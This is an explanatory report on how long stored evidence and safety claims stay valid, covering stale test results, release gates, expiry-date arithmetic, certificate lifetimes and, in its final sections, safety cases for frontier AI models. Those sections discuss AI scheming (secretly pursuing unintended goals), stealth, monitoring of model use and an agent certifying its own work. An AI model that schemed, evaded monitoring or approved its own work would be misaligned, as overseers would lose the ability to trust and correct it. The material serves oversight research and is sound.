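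Recording can also miss dependencies. On Linux, Rattle can't follow programs that bypass the standard system library, as many Go programs do. *yProv4DV* (2026) describes a tool that records the files a Python plotting script opens, but the tool may miss files read through a library it doesn't support. *OpenAI4S* (2026) warns that a missing link in the record of a scientific code run doesn't prove that an output had no inputs.

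A list of files leaves out the clock and outside servers, as REVAL's footprint does. Rattle's designers suggest moving steps that need the current time into a part of the script that always runs. DVC has a similar option, "always_changed", which runs a stage even if its declared dependencies haven't changed. The shop could use it for a stage that downloads the latest delivery records.

The package managers Nix and Guix prevent undeclared reads by building software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the declared inputs. If the shop's evaluation had run this way, it would have stopped on Monday because the file defining "late" was missing from the sandbox, and somebody would have had to declare that file. Sérié chose not to include a sandbox in OxyMake, a tool for running pipelines, because some users' machines don't support isolation and some users don't want it. OxyMake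 therefore relies on users to declare everything their code reads.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend combining records of what jobs actually read with the import analysis from their replay. They have not yet tested this combination, so it is unknown how much of the remaining stale reuse it would prevent.

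## What an oversight record should say about expiry and rechecking

A team can use import analysis and recorded file reads to detect changes in something a claim depends on. It still has to decide what a change means for the claim, and how long to trust the claim if it detects no change. The team can make both decisions when it checks the claim and store them with the evidence. A program can then apply them months later, when the person who ran the check may have forgotten the details or left.

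Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out conditions that a stored result must meet before a release may rely on it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes an Evidence Validity Register, which adds review dates and a rule for reacting to changes. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, lists the kinds of things evidence can depend on. The proposals overlap a good deal and together supply most of the fields in the table below.

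### The fields of a record

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Claim and its limits | Someone reads "all tests pass" as "payments work" |
| Check, with a hash of its rules | A result from an older, weaker check counts as if it came from the present one |
| Result, number of runs and uncertainty | One lucky pass looks as strong as 20 |
| Dependencies, each with a hash | A result for an old version counts for the new one |
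| Importance of each dependency | Every change gets the same response, however minor |
| Intended use | A result for one deployment counts for another |
| Checker and signature | Somebody edits the result or approves their own work |
| Time of the check | A recent report makes old evidence look new |
| Review date and expiry date | The team relies on the evidence for years because no alarm has sounded |
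| Triggers and the response to each | People notice a change but don't know what to rerun |
| Owner | The alert reaches nobody |
| Decisions that rely on the claim | A release stays approved after its evidence has gone stale |
| State, and a link to any newer record | A reader takes an old result for the current one |

Koch sorts dependencies into nine types: source code, requirements, policy, environment, tools, models, datasets, hardware and authority. Working through the types helps people remember dependencies that import analysis can't find. When the online shop started selling in Japan, for example, its code stayed the same, but listing the payment requirements as a dependency in the record would have triggered an alarm. "Authority" covers cases such as an approval by someone who has since lost the right to give it.

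In one of Koch's examples, a product gets a new temperature sensor. If the designers move the sensor's signal to another pin on the circuit board, the team has to retest the chip's software, because that software reads a particular pin. The approved requirement to measure temperature is still valid, and the evidence about the format in which other programs receive the readings may be too.

After a change, Koch's system labels each piece of evidence unchanged, revalidation required, stale or unknown. A team may reuse the evidence only if the label is "unchanged" and the list of dependencies is complete. An incomplete list leads to more rechecking because the system does not detect changes in undeclared dependencies. The labels don't show whether anyone could obtain new evidence, so the record needs a separate entry for claims that are unprovable for now.

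The field for the claim's limits prevents a check from being used as evidence for more than it can establish. Koch lists the properties that each kind of check can establish, and the system rejects any result that goes beyond the list. For example, a unit test can't establish that a person approved the release, and an inventory of software components can't establish that the product meets its requirements. A passing check also doesn't cancel a failed check of the same claim.

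The uncertainty field matters most for claims that something never happens. Suppose a tester tries to make the shop's assistant pay an excessive refund and fails every time. Srivastava calculates that 29 failed attempts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 attempts, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. R-BED requires the team to choose the acceptable rate before the test, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

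### What a release gate should accept

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla consider a stored result valid for a particular release if it meets six conditions:

1. An authorised checker signed it, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The rules for this check (its dependencies, maximum age and permitted signers) are the same as when it ran.
3. The intended use is the same.
4. The result lists every declared dependency, and each stored hash matches the version up for release.
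5. The result is no older than the maximum age.
6. The check passed.

The second condition applies to each check separately, so a team can tighten the rules for its fairness test without repeating its security scan. The gate also determines which checks the release needs independently of the planner, the program that decides what to rerun after a change. A mistake by the planner can therefore cause extra work or delay a release, but it can't let a release through without a required result.

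To test this design, they invented nine manipulations and faults and compared their gate with two simpler ones. The planner-trusting gate approves a release once every check the planner scheduled has passed, as many automated pipelines do. The signature-only gate needs a signed pass for every required check but does not verify who signed the pass or which version it covers.

| Manipulation or fault | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
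|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a check after the data changed, and the team presents the old result | Released | Released | Stopped |
| The result comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Somebody changes a failure to a pass after signing | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| The model's developers sign their own test result | Released | Released | Stopped |
| The result is past its maximum age | Stopped | Released | Stopped |
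| The policy changed before the release | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| The team labels a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Stopped |
| A required check never ran | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| An undeclared dependency changed | Released | Released | Released |

The planner-trusting gate stopped one of the nine, the signature-only gate stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight. The planner-trusting gate stopped the expired result only because the planner reran the check, which then failed. The full gate also approved two legitimate releases and stopped an honest failure, so it didn't get its score by refusing everything.

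As in the test of Assay, the designers chose the manipulations themselves. They also assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key and that authorised checkers reported what they measured. Evidence from real projects supports the result for the undeclared dependency. When the designers ran the histories of the 714 DVC pipelines through the gate, it released all 1,237 commits in which they had found stale reuse.

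The extra checks take almost no time. In 95% of trials, the gate took at most 0.4 milliseconds with nine required checks and at most 45 milliseconds with 1,000.

Koch's gate checks the hashes, the policy and the approval again immediately before the software goes live, because a colleague may have merged another edit since the approval, and customers would then get a different version from the one approved. So far, Koch has shown only that these rules work in the project's own tests, and has no evidence that they reduce defects in practice.

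### Matching the response to the change

The fourth condition treats every changed hash alike. That is fine for the payments tests, which a server can run again. But correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would also void a security review that took two experts a fortnight.

Srivastava's register allows weaker responses. Whoever writes the record marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral to the claim. When a dependency changes, someone classifies the change as major, minor or patch, as in a three-part version number, and the two labels together determine the response.

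| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

When a change is marked "no effect", the team only notes it. When it is marked "review", a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" allows an existing approval to continue until a stated deadline, but the team can't use the evidence for new decisions until it has repeated the test. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved again. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

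Srivastava applies the table to an invented customer-service agent with four pieces of evidence. A major update of the language model invalidates one piece, means a second needs a retest and a third needs a review, and leaves the fourth unaffected. A patch to the system prompt affects none of them.

Srivastava states that nobody has validated the R-BED proposal, describes the table as a set of illustrative defaults, and lists the cost of keeping such records as an open question.

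The table also relies on the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. Somebody could easily have labelled Cook County's one-line edit a patch, although it altered every fairness statistic. With that label, and with the script recorded as "relevant", the table's response would have been "no effect". A one-sentence patch to a system prompt could change an agent's behaviour just as much. It seems safer to rerun low-effort automatic checks after any change to a dependency, and to use the table only where rechecking takes a lot of human work.

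### Choosing an expiry date

Triggers can't cover changes that nobody sees, such as an unannounced update to the payment provider's server. An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. Srivastava suggests that approvals last at most 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring, 180 days for the next group and 365 days for the rest, but doesn't derive these figures from data. A team can work out its own figure from how often claims become false, how much time and money a check takes, and how much harm a false claim does.

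Suppose unseen changes make a claim false at random moments, λ times a year on average, and the team checks every T years. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that the claim becomes false between two checks. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the team relies on a false claim for the remaining T/2. The share of time spent relying on a false claim is therefore about

λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

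With λ = 0.5 and one check a year, the formula gives 25%. The exact share, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), is lower, at 21%, because a second change before the next check has no effect on a claim that is already false.

Now let each check cost c, and let relying on the false claim cost L per year. The yearly cost is

c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/T² = λL/2, so the best interval is

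T = √(2c/(λL))

For λ = 0.5 a year, c = $500 and L = $100,000 a year, T = √(1,000/50,000) = √0.02 = 0.141 years, or about 52 days. The shop would then spend about $3,500 a year on checks and lose about as much to false claims, roughly $7,100 in total.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Checking every 30 days would cost about $8,100 a year, and checking every 90 days would cost about $8,200. Much larger errors are expensive, since weekly checks would cost about $26,600 a year and yearly checks about $21,800.

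The formula assumes that a check always detects a false claim. If a check detects one only half the time, the team finds out one interval later on average. The average delay triples from T/2 to 3T/2, and the best interval falls from 52 days to 30.

λ is the hardest number to find. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's audit implied that 1.2% of commits plausibly altered results. If the same share made a claim false, λ would be about 0.5 per year for a project with 42 commits a year. This is probably too high for a single claim, because they counted a commit if it affected any stage in the pipeline, and an altered result doesn't always make the claim false.

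Good triggers reduce λ, which counts only the changes they miss. If five changes a year can make the claim false and triggers catch none of them, the best interval is 16 days. If triggers catch 90% of them, the best interval is 52 days.

Changes often come in bursts, which a constant rate can't describe. Suppose all five changes in a ten-year period happen on the day the payment provider replaces its system. The average is still 0.5 a year, but with a check every 52 days, the claim is false for about 26 days in the decade, or 0.7% of the time instead of 3.5%. The shop pays for 70 checks, and 69 find nothing. For a claim that becomes false once in ten years, the best interval is 115 days.

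A long busy period causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shop rebuilds its website and, for two months, commits changes at a rate of 1,000 a year. If 1.2% of them make the claim false, λ rises to 12. With a check every 52 days, the claim would be false for about 52% of that period. The best interval during those months is between 10 and 11 days, which cuts the share to about 15%. The shop therefore needs to shorten its expiry dates before a busy period, or let a large number of commits trigger a recheck.

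### Expiry dates in other fields

Medical research can help test the assumption of a constant rate. A systematic review collects all the trials of a treatment and combines their results, and new trials can make it out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews and looked for signals that they needed updating, such as newly reported harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of the main effect. Half of the reviews went at least 5.5 years without a signal.

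A constant rate with that median would be 0.126 signals a year, which predicts signals for 12% of reviews in the first year and 22% in the first two years. The study found 15% and 23%, so a constant rate fits fairly well here. It fails at the start, because 7% of the reviews already had a signal on the day of publication.

Those reviews were out of date from the start because the searches for trials had ended long before publication. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of the search. An expiry date should therefore run from the time of the check, because the evidence has already aged by the date of the report.

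Reviews about the heart and circulation needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, so a single expiry date would suit few subjects. Because the formula takes a square root, a claim that becomes false 2.7 times as fast needs checking only about 1.6 times as often.

Web certificates now expire sooner than they used to. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a web address, and a browser uses it to confirm that it has reached the real site. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) compares certificates to stored results that browsers reuse until they expire. If an address changes hands before its certificate expires, the previous owner still has a valid certificate and could impersonate the site.

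Such an event can trigger the issuer to revoke a certificate. But Ma and colleagues report that Chrome and Edge didn't check whether sites' certificates had been revoked, and that browsers which did check often connected anyway if they got no answer. A browser can check an expiry date against the clock, without a message from anyone.

Ma and colleagues simulated shorter lifetimes for certificates that had gone stale. A 90-day limit removed 75% to 87% of the days these certificates were stale but still valid, depending on the cause, while a 215-day limit removed 36% to 45%. The simulation didn't include renewals, so it probably overstates the benefit. For stolen keys, the 90-day limit removed 75% of the stale days but would have kept only about 1% of the certificates from going stale, because nearly all the thefts happened before the certificates were 90 days old.

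In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers agreed in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers voted for the plan, and five issuers abstained. According to Helme, the maximum fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, is moving sooner, and heise online's *Web PKI* reports that its standard lifetime will drop from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 a year later.

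The ballot also limits the age of the check behind a certificate. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer confirms that the applicant controls the web address. Under the old rules, it could reuse that confirmation for 398 days, so the check could be up to 796 days old by the time the certificate expired. The final rules allow 10 days of reuse and 47 days of validity, for a maximum of 57. Similarly, under R-BED, an approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on.

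Software updates also need expiry dates because attackers can resend old files. The Update Framework, a design for protecting updates against attackers, uses signed files that list the versions a computer should install. An attacker who can't forge a signature can keep sending an old list, so that the computer is never told about a later security fix. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack. Checking the signature doesn't help, because the old list's signature is still valid.

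The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that every signed file therefore includes an expiry date. An early specification on the website of Nmap, a network-scanning project, requires the update to end with an error once that date has passed. Files that rarely change can have longer expiry periods, and Red Hat's example settings give two of them 26 weeks. Someone who wanted to keep a stale safety test in use could likewise block the alerts about it, but the expiry date would still pass.

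### Dates against triggers

A trigger can catch a change sooner than an expiry date. If the shop's fee table changes, its new hash can start a test run within minutes. With a 52-day expiry date, the shop would charge the wrong amount for 26 days on average. Triggers also avoid unnecessary rechecks when nothing has changed. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews, had a policy of updating them every two years. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites research in which only 3% to 9% of updates changed the results and conclusions, and questions whether two years suits every review.

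It takes less work to look for signs of change first and repeat the full check only where there are some. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that did this for 24 reviews in 2011 and 2012 and gave each one a priority for updating. The first check came 11 to 62 months after the reviews' original searches. A system that relies on signs of change therefore still needs a date by which someone must look for them.

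Expiry dates can also lead people to extend the date without checking anything. Automation can make this worse. Ma and colleagues point out that software which renews certificates unattended may do so just before an owner sells the address, which extends a claim that is about to become false. The shop can guard against this by accepting a new expiry date only with new evidence, such as the output of a fresh test run, or with a reviewer's signed reason for keeping the old result.

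Very short expiry periods can lead people to abandon the system. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained because it considered the step from 100 to 47 days "too drastic". It feared that sites without automatic renewal might give up encrypted connections. Developers might similarly ask for permanent exceptions if every check in their company expired weekly.

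Too many triggers cause alert fatigue. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's audit, 26 of the 40 cases had nothing to fix. Someone who received an alert for every case might soon start to dismiss alerts unread, as some developers at Google did with flaky tests. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend comparing the outputs of a rerun instead of its inputs. A program can then repeat the check and alert a person only if the result has changed.

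Small changes can also add up without setting off a trigger. If each patch has a 1% chance of making a claim false, it is reasonable to ignore any one patch, but after 69 the claim is more likely than not to be false (0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5). R-BED's table doesn't account for this, and Srivastava advises each organisation to set a limit on accumulated changes. A team could require a retest after a set number of patches since the last check, such as ten. It could also measure change by comparing the current version with the one it tested, instead of with yesterday's.

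For most claims it makes sense to use both methods, with triggers for every dependency that a program can watch and an expiry date for the rest. If the period before expiry is short enough, it can replace the trigger. Ristić's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* describes certificates that last at most seven days and carry no revocation information, because a stolen one soon stops working. Similarly, a check that takes a minute could run daily instead of waiting for a trigger.

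### A record for the payments module

Suppose Monday's test ran on 30 November 2026, and the shop stored the run as record P-17. On Friday morning, an administrator rebuilds the test machine for the next release, and the rebuild installs version 2.5.0 of the currency package.

The package's hash no longer matches P-17. The record lists the package as critical and the change is minor, so R-BED's table requires a retest. The gate blocks any release with version 2.5.0 until the retest is done. Release 88, which has been live since Monday evening, still uses version 2.4.1, so P-17 remains valid evidence for it.

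The payments suite runs at 11:20, and 211 of 212 tests pass. A test of half-cent rounding fails, and fails again in two reruns, because the new package rounds differently. The shop stores this failure as P-18. A programmer adapts the payments code in commit b7e2, and at 16:40 all 212 tests pass. The shop stores this result as P-19.

| Field | P-17 | P-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | All payments tests pass | The same |
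| Limits | No test covers refunds in foreign currencies | The same |
| Intended use | Sales in euros and dollars | The same |
| Code (source, critical) | Commit a41c, with the cone hash of the payments module | Commit b7e2, with the new cone hash |
| Currency package (environment, critical) | Version 2.4.1 and its hash | Version 2.5.0 and its hash |
| Test machine (environment, relevant) | Digest of Monday's image, with memory and time limits | Digest of Friday's image, with the same limits |
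| Fee table (dataset, critical) | Hash of the table | The same hash |
| Payment rules (requirement, critical) | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Provider's test server (environment, critical) | No hash available; last contact Monday 14:05 | No hash available; last contact Friday 16:40 |
| Check | Command for the payments suite, with hashes of the test files and of the rules for this check | The same |
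| Result | 212 of 212 passed; the timeout test also ran 20 times on two machines and failed once, with two failures allowed | 212 of 212 passed; the timeout test also ran 20 times on two machines and never failed |
| Checker | The test server ran the suite and signed the output | The same |
| Time of check | 30 November 2026, 14:05 | 4 December 2026, 16:40 |
| Review by | 7 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
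| Expires | 21 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 |
| Triggers | Any changed hash, a notice from the provider, or new payment rules | The same |
| Response | Rerun the suite; tell the owner only if the result changes | The same |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of payments |
| Decision that relies on it | Release 88 | Release 89 |
| State | Superseded by P-19 on 4 December 2026 | Current |

The expiry dates are 52 days after each check, and the review dates leave two weeks to rerun the suite and fix any failures. The provider's server has no hash to compare, so only the expiry date protects against changes the provider doesn't announce. The test server provides the signature because the coding agent that wrote the change shouldn't certify its own work.

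At 17:30 the gate compares all the hashes again, and release 89 replaces release 88. P-17 becomes "superseded", but the shop keeps it, along with P-18. An auditor can use P-17 to see why somebody approved release 88, and the next programmer can see from P-18 that commit a41c doesn't work with version 2.5.0.

The old record may become useful again. If release 89 causes trouble and the shop wants to go back to release 88 before 21 January, the hashes in P-17 will match again, and the shop will only have to check whether the provider's server has changed. But the security scan is a separate claim with its own record. Because of Wednesday's flaw in version 2.4.1, "no known vulnerabilities" is no longer true of release 88, and the gate would refuse it. To go back anyway, someone with the authority to do so would have to sign an exception for that release with an end date. Koch's gate would then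 store the outcome as "waived" instead of "pass".

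## How long safety claims about deployed models last

The shop can renew its payments claim by rerunning 212 tests, but a company that claims an AI system is safe enough to use can't renew that claim with a single command. The claim depends on many tests, on reasoning about what the results mean, and on assumptions about who will use the system and how closely people will watch it. Any of these can change, and renewing the claim may take months.

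### What a safety case depends on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Each case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that tests or other evidence can support.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argues that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of how people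 train, use and monitor it. DeepMind argues from tests on stand-in tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

A later version of Gemini could acquire whichever ability the earlier version lacked. An incident could also show that an AI can do severe harm without stealth, which would undermine the safety case for the earlier version too. The table lists the main kinds of change that can invalidate a safety case.

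| What changes | Why the case may fail |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The test results describe an earlier model |
| Its tools or memory | Tests without them may understate what the system can do |
| Its permissions | The same mistake can now do more damage |
| Its users | The new users may have weaker oversight or other purposes |
| Attack methods | Safeguards that stopped the old attacks may not stop the new ones |
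| Knowledge | A study or an incident refutes a step in the argument |

Test results go stale when a model's weights change. A new attack method can also show that the original tests were too weak, even if the system hasn't changed. A company that monitors only its own system for changes will therefore miss some events that can invalidate its safety case.

### Staying below a threshold until the next test

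The reviewers of the DeepMind case recommend that anyone who reviews a safety case ask how long it is valid, and why. The question matters here because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase abilities that the model lacks, according to the case. The reviewers conclude that the case should specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory. Unless the case specifies this, nobody can tell whether adding a new tool invalidates it.

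Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly addresses how long a safety result holds. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

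This works only if the gap between the alert threshold (a) and the critical level (c) exceeds the largest improvement before the next test (g), so that a + g < c.

One release can bring a large improvement. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The index does not measure dangerous abilities, but suppose a company had set an alert threshold of 30% and a critical threshold of 40% on a similar test that does. With the same scores, Fable 5.2 would have passed both thresholds even though Fable 5.1 had not triggered the alert.

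Several releases can also fall within one test interval. Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). By 9 November it had released at least six later models: Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. That is about one every six and a half weeks, so an interval of three to six months would span two to four releases.

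Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) times full assessments by events instead of a fixed interval. Google carries one out before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if two conditions hold: the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check for such improvements, Google examines various versions as they finish post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training.

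Google compares each of these versions with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can't avoid another one merely because each step is small. It may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is reducing the margin. The weak point is the screening, which relies on facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may add short tests for dangerous abilities at this stage, but the framework doesn't require them, so a model that had improved mainly at one dangerous skill might pass the screening.

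The rule also refers to external release, whereas DeepMind's safety case concerns internal use. Google says it manages risk throughout development, but employees could use a new model before the full assessment is due.

### A claim that lasts three months

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety claim with a fixed period. In its imagined scenario, a company called RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that share a workspace with people.

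RobotCorp could not adopt DeepMind's case as it stood, because it depended on oversight that exists inside Google and does not come with the model when a customer buys it. DeepMind had also left "severe harm" undefined, and its reviewers took the term to mean, among other things, losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit is $10 million in losses, no deaths and at most one casualty.

The new claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance among the possible causes, with 1 in 20,000 for human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for the agent's mistakes and its scheming.

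The period a claim covers matters as much as the probability it allows. If RobotCorp renews the claim every three months at the same limit of 1 in 10,000, it accepts a risk of up to 4 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 2,500. Over ten years, that adds up to as much as 40 in 10,000, or 1 in 250.

RobotCorp records the agent's configuration (its model version, scaffold and permissions). If any of these changes during the three months, the agent can still propose code changes but can't merge them into the product until RobotCorp has rerun the evaluations and the new configuration has passed. An update from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 in the second week would therefore suspend merging at once, with about eleven weeks left on the claim.

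When a safety claim expires, whether by date or by trigger, code that has already left the company is not recalled. A hidden defect in that code could injure somebody years later, and RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of its products. If the company confirms that the agent was scheming, it removes everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version, audits every product that contains the agent's work, and then recalls products if necessary. Physical limits on the robots, which software can't override, are meant to contain harm from any defects the audit misses.

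RobotCorp is fictional, and the evidence for its code-oversight controls is still to come. Barrett and colleagues list as an open objection that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. They also changed the decision under review from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. Their example shows how to write a claim with an expiry date and a trigger, but it does not show that a company could meet one.

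The trigger also works only if RobotCorp notices the change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's maker may update it without telling the companies that build on it. RobotCorp would then keep merging code from a configuration it had never tested, as it would if an alias moved to a new model. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to give customers component safety cases, which provide safety evidence for an identified configuration, but report that developers do not currently do so.

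### Updating the case or widening it

Lee and colleagues write that in older branches of engineering, once a system has passed its checks, its safety case changes little until the next design change or round of certification. They argue that this doesn't suit AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. One of their four proposed patterns for safety cases therefore deals with continuous evolution, meaning updates and redeployment.

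The proposed software would add new results to the safety case after every round of design or testing and link its claims to live measurements. A government body or accredited outsider would check whether the evidence was authentic and the safeguards still worked, and a registry would store the approved versions. This system is mainly meant to keep the safety case up to date, whereas RobotCorp's rule restricts the agent until somebody has revalidated the claim.

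Like REVAL's repeated checks, automatic updates can keep evidence up to date without making a weak test stronger. Barrett and colleagues raise a related concern that AI-written safety documents can appear coherent even when nobody understands the system well enough to make a decision about it.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that most work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on deployment, when developers test a finished model and report that they found no serious problem. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. For an AI model, the case might also cover changes to training that limit its knowledge of weapons.

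Evidence from development can stay useful longer than a test result. A failed attempt to make a model produce dangerous instructions becomes weaker evidence of safety once people have found better methods. If a developer removed certain documents from the training data, that stays true of those weights. But a model with a search tool may find the missing documents online, so even a lasting fact about training can stop supporting a safety claim.

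The comparison with engines is also limited. Engineers know a good deal about which design choices keep an engine from breaking apart. If Lee and colleagues are right that AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, records of development can add to those tests but can't replace them.

### When the EU Code requires a new report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign.

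The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has signed the Code to write a Model Report before it puts such a model on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. That list is close to what the reviewers wanted from DeepMind.

The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter gives five examples:

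1. One of the listed conditions has occurred.
2. The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
3. People are using the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems.
4. The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better ways of testing models.

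If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the report and a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For other triggers, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". Once the company has confirmed the updated report, it normally has five business days to give the EU's AI Office access to it.

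A company must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

These exceptions make the scheduled date less effective at protecting against changes that nobody has noticed. An unchanged model can become more dangerous when somebody invents a new attack, but the company may skip the scheduled update because the model is the same. The fifth trigger covers new attacks, but only after the company learns of them. With frequent releases, a model could also drop out of the company's most capable group before its first six months are over, even though customers still use it. After that, only the triggers would apply.

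### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models available to the public on a stated coverage date, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report appears six months later, the information in the old one could be about seven months old by then.

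Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. It may reach that conclusion some time after employees begin using the model. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

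OpenAI describes its reassessments in more general terms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says an internal advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, with "an ongoing commitment to reassess" them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework for Californian law and the EU Code that covers model reports and updates to the framework, but the announcement gives no intervals.

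A finding about OpenAI's model Astra shows how a trigger can work in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company judged that the unreleased Astra might have reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI already required monitoring of training and evaluation runs that used tools, and it then extended this to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September further evaluations had convinced the company that the model met the critical level. The August judgement had lasted 25 days, and better evidence could explain the new conclusion even if the model had not changed.

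Companies also revise the rules they use to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. The May revision changed the definition of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so an April statement that a model was below "the threshold" refers to an older definition. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend its framework, whose version 2 dates from April 2025. A safety claim should therefore name the version of the rules it relies on.

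Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies that had signed a White House accord in September must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline sets how long an audit stays valid. Unless the standards or the auditors do, a company could keep citing an audit after replacing the models it covered.

OpenAI has also started a programme in which outsiders work on site. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors inside the company might hear about an important change sooner than an auditor who visits once a year, if OpenAI tells them.

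### The price of frequent renewal

Anthropic's early policy set a shorter interval, requiring evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed work lowers the quality of the tests. Testers need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability, and if they run out of time, the model will look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Testing less often can therefore be more informative if the extra time makes the tests better.

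Outside review is slow too. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the DeepMind case, roughly four months of work for one person. If they had reviewed a claim like RobotCorp's from the day it took effect, the claim would have expired as they finished. At Anthropic's recent pace, two newer models would have come out during those three months.

Safety work can also delay research and require more computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in summer 2026 while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

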